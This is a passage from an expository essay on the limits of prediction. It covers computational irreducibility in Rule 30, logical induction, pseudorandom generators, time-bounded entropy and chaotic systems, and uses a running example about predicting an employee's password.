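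The doubling trick fails because of the "or". If p, q and r are the left, middle and right cells, and only the remainder after division by 2 matters, Rule 30 is p + q + r + qr. As Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, points out, dropping the product qr would leave Rule 150, which ordinary algebra handles completely. With the product included, two steps on five cells a, b, c, d and e give

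a + d + e + bd + be + cd + ce + de + bde + cde.

That formula has ten terms, compared with two for Rule 102, and the formulas for more steps keep getting more complicated. Nobody has found a simplification that saves an amount of work comparable to the savings for Rule 102.

### Making the claim precise

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) show in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that a common definition of irreducibility is too strict. It calls a process irreducible if the only way to find its nth state is to go through all the earlier ones. Suppose a program for a cellular automaton stores every row with one cell in the wrong colour, calculates each faulty row from the one before, and corrects the error only at the end. The program never goes through the true earlier rows, but it is not a shortcut either. Under the common definition, such programs would count as another way to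 find the nth state, so hardly anything would be irreducible.

A definition also has to cover all values of n at once, because for any particular n the fastest program just prints the right answer, in the same way that some program prints any given employee's password. The question is whether a single program can do better for every n.

Zwirn and Delahaye start with a simulator, a program that produces the rows E₁, E₂, ..., Eₙ in order. Let T(n) be the time that the most efficient simulator takes, ignoring constant factors. For a rule like Rule 30, whose pattern keeps growing, T(n) is proportional to n². Another program approximates the simulator if it meets two conditions:

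- On the way to its answer, it writes down intermediate results r₁, r₂, ... in order.
- One fixed procedure converts each rᵢ into the true row Eᵢ, in a time that grows more slowly than T(n)/n, the simulator's average time per row.

A rule is computationally irreducible if every program that finds Eₙ for all n approximates the simulator.

They then prove that no program can predict an irreducible rule faster than the most efficient simulator, apart from a constant factor. By the definition, any program that finds Eₙ for all n writes down the intermediate results in order. We can modify it to pause at each result and convert it into the true row. The n conversions together take negligible time compared with T(n). The modified program produces all the rows in order, so it is a simulator and needs at least about T(n). The original program must therefore take about as long.

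Taken literally, the definition is still too strict for whole rows. After n steps, a row of Rule 30 has 2n + 1 cells, but the conversion has to take less than any fixed fraction of n. A program that worked with black and white swapped throughout could not swap a whole row back that quickly, so it would count as a different route even though it saves no time. The definition works better for short results, such as the colour of one cell.

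In a later paper, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) refined the definition and separated two ideas within it. One is that no program reaches the nth state faster than the simulator. The other is that every program has to compute the earlier states on the way. The second implies the first, but not the reverse, because a program might reach the nth state by a completely different route that takes just as long. Someone who only wants a prediction needs to know whether a faster program exists.

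Neither definition establishes that any particular process is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30 and Rule 110 as candidates, along with the powers of two in decimal notation, the factorials and the prime numbers. The last three fail because they have shortcuts, so an obvious step-by-step procedure is weak evidence that no faster one exists. Getting from 2 to 2^1000 takes 999 doublings, or just nine squarings and five doublings. With fast multiplication, the work needed to compute 2^n grows only slightly faster than n, whereas writing out all the powers up to 2^n takes work proportional to n². Similar methods speed up factorials, and mathematicians can find the nth prime by counting primes without listing them all. In a later paper, Zwirn acknowledges that a program computing powers of three can skip most of the earlier ones.

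### Does universality prove irreducibility?

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld took this as proof that Rule 110 is irreducible.

There is a theorem behind that inference. Zwirn and Delahaye explain that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer) by more than a factor of about (log n)² on all its programs, because a larger speed-up would solve certain problems in less than the proven minimum time. But the theorem concerns all programs together, so an individual program can still have a shortcut. For example, an all-white row under Rule 110 stays white for ever, so anyone can predict any later row instantly.

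Wolfram's broader argument has a similar gap, because two systems can be capable of the same computations but differ greatly in how fast they do them. The argument rests on a conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. A predictor would then be no more sophisticated than the system it studies. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram concludes that we can't expect to jump ahead systematically, "with AI or otherwise". In the prize announcement, however, he accepts that universality doesn't determine how long a particular result takes to compute.

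### The third Rule 30 prize question

In October 2019, Wolfram offered a total of $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of the pattern Rule 30 produces from a single black cell. The first is whether the column ever becomes periodic, repeating the same sequence for ever. The second is whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. Of the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black. The third is whether finding the nth cell takes work at least proportional to n.

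Running the rule to find the nth centre cell takes about n²/2 updates, one for each cell in the diamond of cells that can both depend on the starting cell and affect the nth centre cell. If n is a billion, that is 5 × 10^17 updates. The prize question is whether some method needs far fewer than a billion operations. Almost all anyone can prove about the minimum is that a program has to read the digits of n, which takes about 30 operations in binary.

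A "yes" would therefore be weaker than full irreducibility. A method that takes about n operations could still exist, and for the billionth cell it would need 500 million times fewer operations than running the rule. Wolfram does not doubt that someone could use regularities in the pattern to get below n² operations, and says this would be a nice partial result.

A single program would be enough to prove a "no", while proving a "yes" requires a lower bound that holds for every possible program. Wolfram expects a "yes". Statistical tests on the column and an attempt to train a neural network on it have revealed no regularity that Wolfram could use. No solution to the third question appears to have been published by early December 2026.

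If the column became periodic, a predictor could divide n by the period and look up the answer, so the answer to the third question would be "no". Erica Jen made some progress on the periodicity question in 1986 by proving that no two columns can both become periodic. A cell's new colour is the exclusive-or of the left cell's colour and a value that depends only on the other two cells. Anyone who has the colours of two adjacent columns at all times can therefore work out the column to their left, then the next, and so on. If both columns repeated, everything to their left would repeat too, which contradicts the way the pattern started.

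Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, settled the simplest remaining case in September. If the pattern starts with a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column becomes permanently one colour. Suppose a column became permanently black. The "or" would then always be 1, whatever the colour of the cell to the right, so the column could stay black only if the column to its left were permanently white. Condrey proves that a permanently white column requires infinitely many black cells further to the left, which a finite start cannot produce. The case in which a column eventually alternates between two colours is still open.

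Even a proof that the column never repeats would not answer the third question. The Thue–Morse sequence never becomes periodic, but a predictor can find its nth term by reading the binary digits of n. The term is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise.

A second paper from September 2026 gives actual shortcuts for parts of the Rule 30 pattern. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, studies the diagonals that run parallel to the pattern's right-hand edge. Each diagonal eventually repeats and has a formula for its cells. On the eighth diagonal, the cell at step n is black exactly when

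C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16)

is odd, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A known theorem reduces each term to a check on binary digits, so a predictor can find the billionth cell of this diagonal almost immediately.

But the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step. Its nth cell lies on diagonal n + 1, so each cell requires a different formula, which someone must first construct. Nersissian counts this work separately and gives no general bound on it. The paper's upper bound on the degree of the formulas grows like the Fibonacci numbers and reaches about 6 × 10^20 by the hundredth diagonal. The true degrees may be much lower. On the eighth diagonal, the degree is 16, while the bound is 33.

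### Predicting a coarser description

The most important qualification to Wolfram's claim is that people seldom need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a simpler automaton could predict some features of a complicated one. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, which discards information. They then looked for a new rule for the symbols. One step of the new rule on the simplified row had to give the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then simplifying. Replacing a detailed description with a simpler one is called coarse-graining.

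Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples include Rule 146, whose patterns look random. It turns a cell black when the cell and both neighbours are black, or when the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether all three were black. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in the row before, so an all-black block requires nine black cells three steps earlier. A block therefore stays all black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were all black, which is Rule 128. This rule has an obvious shortcut, because a block is all black after 300 steps of Rule 146 if and only if the 603 cells centred on it were all black at the start.

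This prediction is exact, but for most starting rows it isn't informative. If a coin toss decides the colour of each starting cell, the chance that 603 given cells are all black is about 3 × 10^−182, so the answer is practically always "no". The coarse-graining of Rule 110 is even less informative, because it records only where the sequence 01010 occurs. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the description is blank after the first step. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the result trivial.

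They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the other 16, and they could not tell whether the search had failed for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. They continued the work in a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

They constructed a more convincing example in which every cell has two independent parts, one that follows Rule 110 and one that follows Rule 128. If Rule 110 is irreducible, so is the combined system, because predicting all of it includes predicting the Rule 110 part. But someone who cares only about the Rule 128 part can ignore Rule 110 and use the shortcut for Rule 128. The irreducibility of a whole system therefore doesn't imply that any particular feature of it is hard to predict.

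Physics has more useful cases. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. An engineer can still calculate the air pressure from the temperature, volume and amount of air, without tracking individual molecules. Knowing exactly what each molecule was doing would add almost nothing to the calculation.

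How someone describes a process may also affect how irreducible it looks. Zwirn's 2013 paper reports work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with an easy shortcut and rewrote it in an equivalent form that appeared to have none. Someone who saw only the second version might stop looking for a shortcut even though one exists.

### Storing patterns that recur

Other shortcuts depend on the starting state. Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, is universal, like Rule 110. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm nevertheless runs many Life patterns far faster than updating every cell at every step. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, uses Hashlife to illustrate how storing earlier results can reduce later work.

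A cell in Life can influence only its immediate neighbours in one step, so the contents of an 8-by-8 square determine what its central 4-by-4 square will contain two steps later. Hashlife calculates this once and stores the answer in a hash table, which lets a program find a stored item quickly. Whenever the same 8-by-8 square occurs again, anywhere and at any time, the program looks up the answer. It then combines small squares into larger ones. A 16-by-16 square determines its centre four steps ahead, and a 32-by-32 square eight steps ahead. Each doubling of the width also doubles the jump, so the program can quickly compute the state of a pattern very many steps ahead if the pattern keeps repeating itself.

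When the squares rarely repeat, the program has to calculate nearly all of them and fills its memory with answers it never reuses. The same method would work badly on the random-looking part of Rule 30. A stretch of 40 cells has about 10^12 possible colourings, so the same one would hardly ever appear twice in a run of 1,000 steps.

With Hashlife, the amount of computation needed to predict Life can vary greatly between starting patterns, so nobody can tell from the rule alone how much a prediction will need. Life may still be irreducible for some starting patterns.

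### Wolfram's pockets of reducibility

Wolfram's reply to results like these is that every irreducible system also contains "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning features that a predictor can work out with limited effort. He repeated this view in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* in July 2026. On this view, physics succeeds because physicists concentrate on such features, and a mathematical proof uses one to cover infinitely many cases in a finite number of lines.

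A good example in the essay is a three-colour automaton that is supposed to turn a block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. The pattern looks complicated as it develops, and the number of steps before it settles is about 9n, with fluctuations that look random. But its outer boundary can only stay where it is or move inwards, and the pattern inside can never die out. From this, Wolfram shows that the automaton always finishes with exactly 2n cells. The final width is easy to predict for every n, although the exact finishing time may not be.

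The essay also shows the risk of inferring a pocket of reducibility from examples. One small Turing machine seems to add 1 to any number. It does so for every number up to 62, but turns 63 into 72. Someone who had tested only the first 62 cases would have had good reason to trust the pattern, and would have wrongly predicted 64 for the next.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the general thesis hard to test, because Wolfram can attribute a failed prediction to irreducibility and a successful one to a pocket of reducibility. Knowing that pockets exist also doesn't show whether a given feature lies in one. Wolfram concedes this for software, where a programmer can guarantee that a program has no bugs of a certain kind only if the relevant property is predictable. The claim that a specific feature is irreducible, such as the nth centre cell of Rule 30, is much easier to test, because one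 fast program for computing that feature would refute it.

### Brains and passwords

Irreducibility could make titotal's program fail in some versions of the password question. Suppose the employee tells the program that the password encodes 60 successive cells from the centre column of Rule 30, starting at step one trillion. This determines the password, so the only obstacle is the lack of a known shortcut for computing it. Running the rule would take about 5 × 10^23 updates, or 1.6 million years at 10^10 updates a second. If someone found a method that computed the nth cell in only n operations, the program could compute the first of those cells in 100 seconds at the same speed.

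Irreducibility makes no difference if a machine picked the password at random, without any input from the employee. Even if brains were as easy to predict as Rule 102, predicting the employee's brain would not help the program guess the password.

Irreducibility might matter in the case where the employee made up the password. The choice came from a brain, and if that brain is irreducible, the program cannot calculate its detailed activity with much less work than a full simulation. This limits the amount of work but does not directly limit time, because a fast enough computer could run an irreducible process more quickly than the brain does. That computer would still lack the facts that the chat log leaves out.

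No one has proved that a brain is irreducible even in this detailed sense. Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, there might be no way to understand consciousness, but they only assume that it is. Their formal definition also fits brains poorly, because it describes how the required computation grows as the number of steps increases without limit, for a process that runs undisturbed from a fixed start. An employee choosing a password, by contrast, makes one choice on one day, after years of outside influences.

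Most importantly, the program only needs to predict the password, not the brain's detailed activity. Bonneau's counts of popular passwords already support a first guess without a model of anyone's neurons. To show that irreducibility prevents a better guess, someone would have to show that the available evidence contains further clues to the password, and that no method can extract them with much less computation than simulating the person would take. titotal's essay establishes neither claim, and no proven result about cellular automata does either.

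## Assigning probabilities to answers one could compute but has not

Suppose the employee's password encodes 60 distant cells from the centre column of Rule 30, and the program has to guess before it can compute them. The rule and the starting row determine every cell, so under standard probability theory the program must already give the true colours a probability of one. It therefore can't give each cell a 50% chance of being black, even though that seems sensible because almost exactly half of the first billion cells in the column are black.

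### Logical omniscience

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain the problem with a digit of π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so it holds in every possible situation in which 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires that whenever A implies B,

P(A) ≤ P(B).

Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7, even if they have never calculated it. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

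*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) starts from a puzzle posed by the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

The usual argument for the laws of probability makes the problem worse. If someone's probabilities break these laws, a bookmaker can offer them a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. Ellery Eells pointed out that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. If the bettor gives the digit a 10% chance of being a 7, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can always choose the winning side. To be safe from all such bookmakers, the bettor would have to be logically omniscient.

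Scientists run into the same difficulty with old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein calculated in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the difference, physicists took this as strong support for the new theory. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would already have compared every possible theory with the data, so Einstein's calculation would have given it no reason to become more confident.

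Garrabrant and colleagues separate two ways of being unsure about the output of a computer whose program is known. In the first, the input comes from a coin toss that nobody saw. This is the information barrier, because an observer would have to look at the coin to know the output. In the second, the program reports whether a distant digit of π is even. This is the computation barrier, because an observer could find the digit by thinking for long enough. Bayes' theorem shows how to update after seeing the coin but doesn't help with the digit.

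### Good's and Hacking's weaker rules

Suppose the employee reveals that a PIN is the last four digits of 7^123. A perfect Bayesian reasoner immediately gives the correct PIN a probability of one. A real person might start by giving all 10,000 PINs the same chance. They then notice that every power of 7 is odd, which leaves 5,000 PINs. The last two digits of the powers repeat in the cycle 07, 49, 43, 01, so 7^123 ends in 43, which leaves 100 PINs. Finishing the multiplication gives 6343. The person's chance of guessing correctly has risen from one in 10,000 to certainty without any new evidence about the employee.

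In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker standard of consistency for people who have worked out only some of the consequences of their beliefs. Under this standard, people may change a probability because they have thought for longer. Good later called such probabilities dynamic and applied the idea to computer chess, where a program's estimate of its chance of winning changes as it analyses a position, although the pieces have not moved.

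In standard theory, a person spreads probability over everything that is logically possible, which here is only 6343. Hacking instead asked them to spread it over everything that is possible as far as they know, which is 10,000 PINs at first and 5,000 once they realise that the answer is odd. He did not require someone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, to be certain of B until they have put the two together. Under these rules, a bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor has no guaranteed profit.

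Both approaches permit the person in the example to reason as they did, but they also permit many other assignments of probability. Someone who starts by giving 1234 a 90% chance breaks no rule until they notice that the answer must be odd. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this problem for Hacking and others who relax the link between A and B until someone proves it. They object that the approach gives no guidance on which probabilities to hold before the proof.

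### Logical induction

Mathematicians hold reasonable opinions about unproved statements. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs are exactly two apart. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would have learned nothing from Zhang's proof, because the result follows from the axioms.

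Logical induction is a theory of how such opinions should develop. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 30% corresponds to a price of 30 cents. A slow theorem prover releases more proved statements each day. Traders buy and sell at the day's prices, using any strategy computable in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

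Suppose a reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader can buy one share a day. Once the prover releases the statement, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents on each further purchase without added risk.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run a logical inductor, and they describe one. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders and combines them into one fund, with a cap on each trader's losses and smaller stakes for traders further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the fund gains at most 2^−n dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true, so the fund gains at most $1 over all days. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the fund could too, which these prices prevent.

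The reasoner therefore has to learn any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, and has no general proof that it never prints anything else. The prover can confirm each case only by running the program. For large enough n, the reasoner gives the claim that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2 a probability near one by day n, even if the confirmation comes much later. Its probabilities for the three outputs also add up to nearly one, even if it cannot yet tell which is right.

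Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of π at positions that grow so quickly that the reasoner cannot compute them in time. If a tenth of these digits are 7s and no efficient method predicts which ones, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares at that price and pay out an average of 10 cents on each. Each price moves to zero or $1 once the prover reaches that digit. Under similar assumptions, the inductor would give each distant cell of Rule 30 the 50% probability that seemed sensible at the start.

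Even a reasoner with the right probabilities can look badly calibrated. In one example, statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and in each block a single remote digit of π decides whether the statements are all true or all false. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each statement a probability of 50%. After the block of 1,000, however, at least 90% of the statements so far will be true, or at least 90% will be false. Ordinary calibration tests assume the cases are less closely related.

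The main drawback of logical induction is that its guarantees concern the long run. An inductor would still satisfy the definition if all its probabilities on the 23rd day were replaced with zeros, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from a single bad day. The guarantees are therefore of little use to titotal's program, which has to name one password after one month. There is also no computable limit on how long an inductor takes to become confident in a provable statement, because such a limit could be used to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do.

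The algorithm also doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way their inductor updates its beliefs isn't very transparent. Still, the theory shows that a reasoner can give sensible probabilities to sums it has not done, which standard probability theory does not allow.

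### Pseudorandom generators

Computers usually get their random numbers from a fixed rule. The programming library JAX, for instance, produces them by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using a secret number, the seed, as the key. Anyone who has the seed can reproduce the whole sequence.

Cryptographers have a precise standard for such rules. A pseudorandom generator G turns a random seed s of k bits into a longer output of n bits. Let D be any polynomial-time test that answers 1 when it takes a string to be random, and let u be a string of n truly random bits. G is pseudorandom if

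|P(D(G(s)) = 1) − P(D(u) = 1)| ≤ ε(k)

for every such test, where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², or one divided by any other fixed power of k. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to a condition on prediction. No polynomial-time predictor that sees the output so far can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but which no efficient method can reverse for more than a negligible share of random inputs. If P equals NP, no such generators exist.

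Suppose the employee's password manager generates all its passwords, each ten characters of letters and digits, from a 128-bit seed. To an efficient program without the seed, the next password is as unpredictable as a truly random one. Whether this unpredictability comes from missing information or limited computation depends on what else the program has.

If a program has only the chat log, missing information prevents it from predicting the password exactly. Even with unlimited computation, it could not determine which seed the manager used, and the possible seeds produce practically every password with nearly equal probability.

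If the program also has three of the employee's old passwords from the same manager, the barrier to predicting the next one is computation. Three passwords carry about 179 bits, more than the seed's 128. The expected number of wrong seeds that would produce all three is about 6 × 10^−16, so the old passwords almost certainly determine the seed, and therefore the next password. But trying every seed at 10^10 a second would take about 10^21 years. With only two old passwords, about 480 seeds would fit, so even with unlimited computation the program would have only about a one in 480 chance of guessing the next password.

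The table gives the program's remaining uncertainty about the next password, on the assumption that the generator is secure.

| What the program has | With unlimited computation | With realistic computation |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log only | 59.5 bits | 59.5 bits |
| Two old passwords | about 9 bits | about 59.5 bits |
| Three old passwords | almost 0 bits | about 59.5 bits |
| The seed | 0 bits | 0 bits |

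A realistic program would do equally badly in the first three cases, so one could not tell from its failures which barrier was responsible. The program also could not use a statistical test on the old passwords to find out whether they came from a generator or from dice, because a secure generator passes every efficient test by definition.

### Entropy for an observer with limited time

The last column of the table needs a measure other than Shannon's entropy, which assumes unlimited computation. Finzi and colleagues define one by looking for the best short description of some data X. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the possible data, and draw samples from them, within T steps. From these they choose the one that minimises

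|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities, which is small if the program predicts well. For the best program, |P| is called the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and it measures the structure that an observer with T steps can use. The other term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

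A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every series the same probability predicts the tosses as well as any other. The repeating string 010101... is low in both, since a short program predicts it perfectly.

For a secure generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy of the output, for observers limited to polynomial time, lies between

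n − 2 − nε(k) and n + c,

where c is a fixed constant. This is nearly the maximum for n bits. The epiplexity is at most c + nε(k), so there is almost no structure to learn. Shannon's entropy for the same output is only k, the length of the seed. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, Shannon's measure gives 128 bits of uncertainty and the time-bounded measure gives nearly a million. (The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so these figures are only an illustration.)

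The generator therefore increases time-bounded entropy by about n − k bits, even though it follows a fixed rule. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, by which no processing of the chat could reveal more about the name of the employee's cat than the chat itself does. The inequality concerns uncertainty for an observer who can carry out any computation, including working back from the output to the seed. The generator adds no uncertainty for that observer, but an observer with limited time cannot do the computation needed to recover the seed.

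#### Training models on Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues also estimated both quantities experimentally. They ran three cellular automata for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, starting from random rows, and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row. Each dataset contained 100 million tokens, the units that language models read. The starting row determines the final row, so the Shannon entropy of the final row given the starting row is zero for all three automata.

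| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict almost perfectly | low | low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | medium | high |

Rule 15 is easy because each cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the pattern has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly regular patterns, so the model had more to learn from it than from either of the others.

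The result for Rule 30 is less general than it looks. Running the rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 updates, which an ordinary computer finishes almost instantly. Anyone who has the rule can write a short program that predicts every final row with far less computation than training a language model. Training this kind of model in this way did not produce that program. Finzi and colleagues present their procedures as ways to estimate upper bounds, and here the true time-bounded entropy for an observer with the same computing power is close to zero.

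A second experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows that the direction of a prediction matters. They ran Rule 30 for only eight steps and trained models on the starting and final rows in both orders. When the starting row came first, the model predicted the final row as well as Shannon's theory allows. When the final row came first, the model's predictions of the starting row stayed worse than that limit as the rows grew longer. Some final rows have more than one possible starting row, but Shannon's limit already accounts for this.

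Shannon's total for the two rows is the same in either order, so his measure cannot explain the gap, but the computation each order requires can. For example, it is easy to multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633, but harder to factor 8,633 into 89 and 97. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap exists for any one-way function that matches each input with a different output of the same length. Rule 30 isn't a function of exactly that kind, and researchers only conjecture that it is hard to run backwards.

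The forward results also fit the idea that the amount of computation matters more than the rule. The model learned Rule 30 completely over eight steps, where each cell depends on at most 17 starting cells, but not at all over 48 steps, where a cell can depend on all 64.

### Stored results that replace computation

Chess endgame tables list whether each position with only a few pieces left is a win, a draw or a loss. A computer builds them by starting from checkmates and working backwards. The tables for up to seven pieces cover more than 400 trillion positions. The rules of chess determine every entry, so a player with unlimited computation would gain nothing from the tables, but a real player can replace an enormous calculation with one look-up.

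Sunehag calls this work-reducing information, meaning stored information that lowers the least amount of work a task requires when everything else stays the same. In a simple model of the trade, a checking program accepts exactly one string of n bits, and a searcher tests candidates one at a time. With a hint that gives the first λ bits, the search takes at most

2^(n − λ)

tests, so every bit of the hint halves the work. For a 60-bit string and 10^10 tests a second, a search without a hint takes up to 3.7 years. With a 20-bit hint, it takes less than two minutes. Conversely, a searcher who can spend only 30 days needs a hint of six bits to be sure of finishing.

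Other methods save a different amount of work per stored bit. A short program can save much more work than its length in bits would suggest. The shortcut for Rule 102, for example, stays the same length however many steps it skips, so it saves more work as the number of steps grows. Sunehag also stresses that finding or building whatever a system stores is a separate task that takes work of its own. Hashing every possible password in advance takes at least as long as one full search, so an attacker benefits only if they have several stolen hashes to look up in the same table.

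Computation can replace a hint only because the checking program can test whether a string is correct. With only the chat log, titotal's program has nothing to check its candidates against, so no amount of computation would make up for a missing hint. More generally, a predictor can use computation in place of stored information only when its evidence already determines the answer.

### Why the distinction still matters

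A program that cannot compute a cell of Rule 30 before it has to bet should accept the same odds on the cell as on a coin toss it cannot see. For a single bet with fixed resources, it makes no difference whether the program lacks computing power or information. The difference matters when the program's resources change or its opponent has more of them. A faster computer or a better algorithm could reveal the cell but not the coin. Someone betting on the cell should therefore be wary of an opponent with a larger computer, which would give no advantage in a bet on the coin.

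Time-bounded entropy is never lower than Shannon entropy, and the difference between them is the uncertainty that a predictor could remove with enough time. With three old passwords, the difference is nearly all of the 59.5 bits. With the chat log alone, it is practically zero, so more computing time would barely help. The difference is hard to measure in practice, as the experiment with Rule 30 showed, because a model's failure may only mean that it missed a simple method.

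A computation barrier can also disappear without warning. The security of a generator depends on unproved conjectures, as the security of HAWK did. If someone found a practical algorithm that proved P equals NP, a program with three old passwords could compute the seed and open the lock on its first guess. If the employee had rolled dice for each password instead, that guess would still have one chance in 8.4 × 10^17 of being right. To distinguish these cases, the program would need information about how the employee made the passwords, such as which password manager the company uses.

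## Chaotic systems: small measurement errors that grow

The password program was missing entire facts, such as the seed of a generator or the name of a cat. A predictor can also have every relevant fact, but only to a limited number of decimal places. That precision is enough for most purposes, but not for a chaotic system, where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially with time and the missing decimal places eventually affect the outcome substantially.

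### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) describes a simple case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, part of Heninger and Johnson's investigation of chaos for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A ball bounces at constant speed and without friction between three round discs arranged in a triangle. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between the discs are L = 5 cm wide.

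Suppose two balls approach a disc on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. Those directions differ by an angle of at least d/R, and the bounce doubles the angle. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between them is at least

L × 2d/R = (2L/R) d = 5d.

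Every further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five again. If a player knows the ball's starting position to within 10^−10 metres, about the diameter of an atom, then after 12 bounces the error has grown to

5^12 × 10^−10 m = 2.4 cm.

This is more than the radius of a disc, so the ball may miss the next disc altogether even if the player calculated that it would hit the centre.

A player who measures ten times more precisely can predict only about 1.4 more bounces (log 10 / log 5). To predict 24 bounces instead of 12, the player would have to measure 244 million times more precisely. Each bounce uses up log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of the original measurement, so 12 bounces use up the roughly 28 bits needed to specify a position to within an atom's width on a scale of 2.4 cm.

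This is an information barrier. Every starting position within the margin of error fits the player's evidence, and these positions send the ball to different places, so even unlimited computation could not pick out the right one. The calculation is easy. Heninger notes that someone with the exact starting position could follow the ball with a straightedge and compass. A computer would need to carry 2.3 extra bits per bounce to stop its own rounding errors from growing, or only about 700 decimal digits for 1,000 bounces.

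### Chaotic processes with shortcuts

Chaos is therefore different from computational irreducibility. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step, and drop the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves each digit one place to the left, so each step simply deletes the first digit after the point:

0.101101 → 0.01101 → 0.1101 → 0.101.

A predictor can find the state after a million steps by skipping the first million binary digits of the starting number, so the process has a nearly ideal shortcut. It is also chaotic, because any error doubles at every step. Someone who has measured the starting number to 30 binary digits knows nothing about the state after 30 steps.

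The starting row of Rule 30 is known exactly, but nobody has found a shortcut for computing later cells in its centre column. A faster computer would help with Rule 30 but not with the doubling rule, which requires a more precise measurement.

### Lorenz's finite horizon for weather

In classical physics, a pinball player who could keep improving the measurement could predict any number of bounces. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that for some fluids, better measurements can't extend predictions indefinitely. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed that these fluids obey deterministic laws but are "observationally indistinguishable" from fluids that do not.

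The atmosphere moves on many scales at once, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide. As *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* summarises the theory, errors double faster on small scales than on large ones, and they spread from small scales to larger ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that errors take five days to spread from ordinary storms to the largest weather patterns, 2.5 days to reach storms from the next smaller scale, 1.25 days from the scale below that, and so on. The total is

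5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10 days.

Measuring ever smaller gusts extends the forecast only by the tiny terms at the end of this sum, and the forecast still fails within ten days. In pinball, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same 1.4 bounces to the prediction, so better measurement can extend it without a fixed limit.

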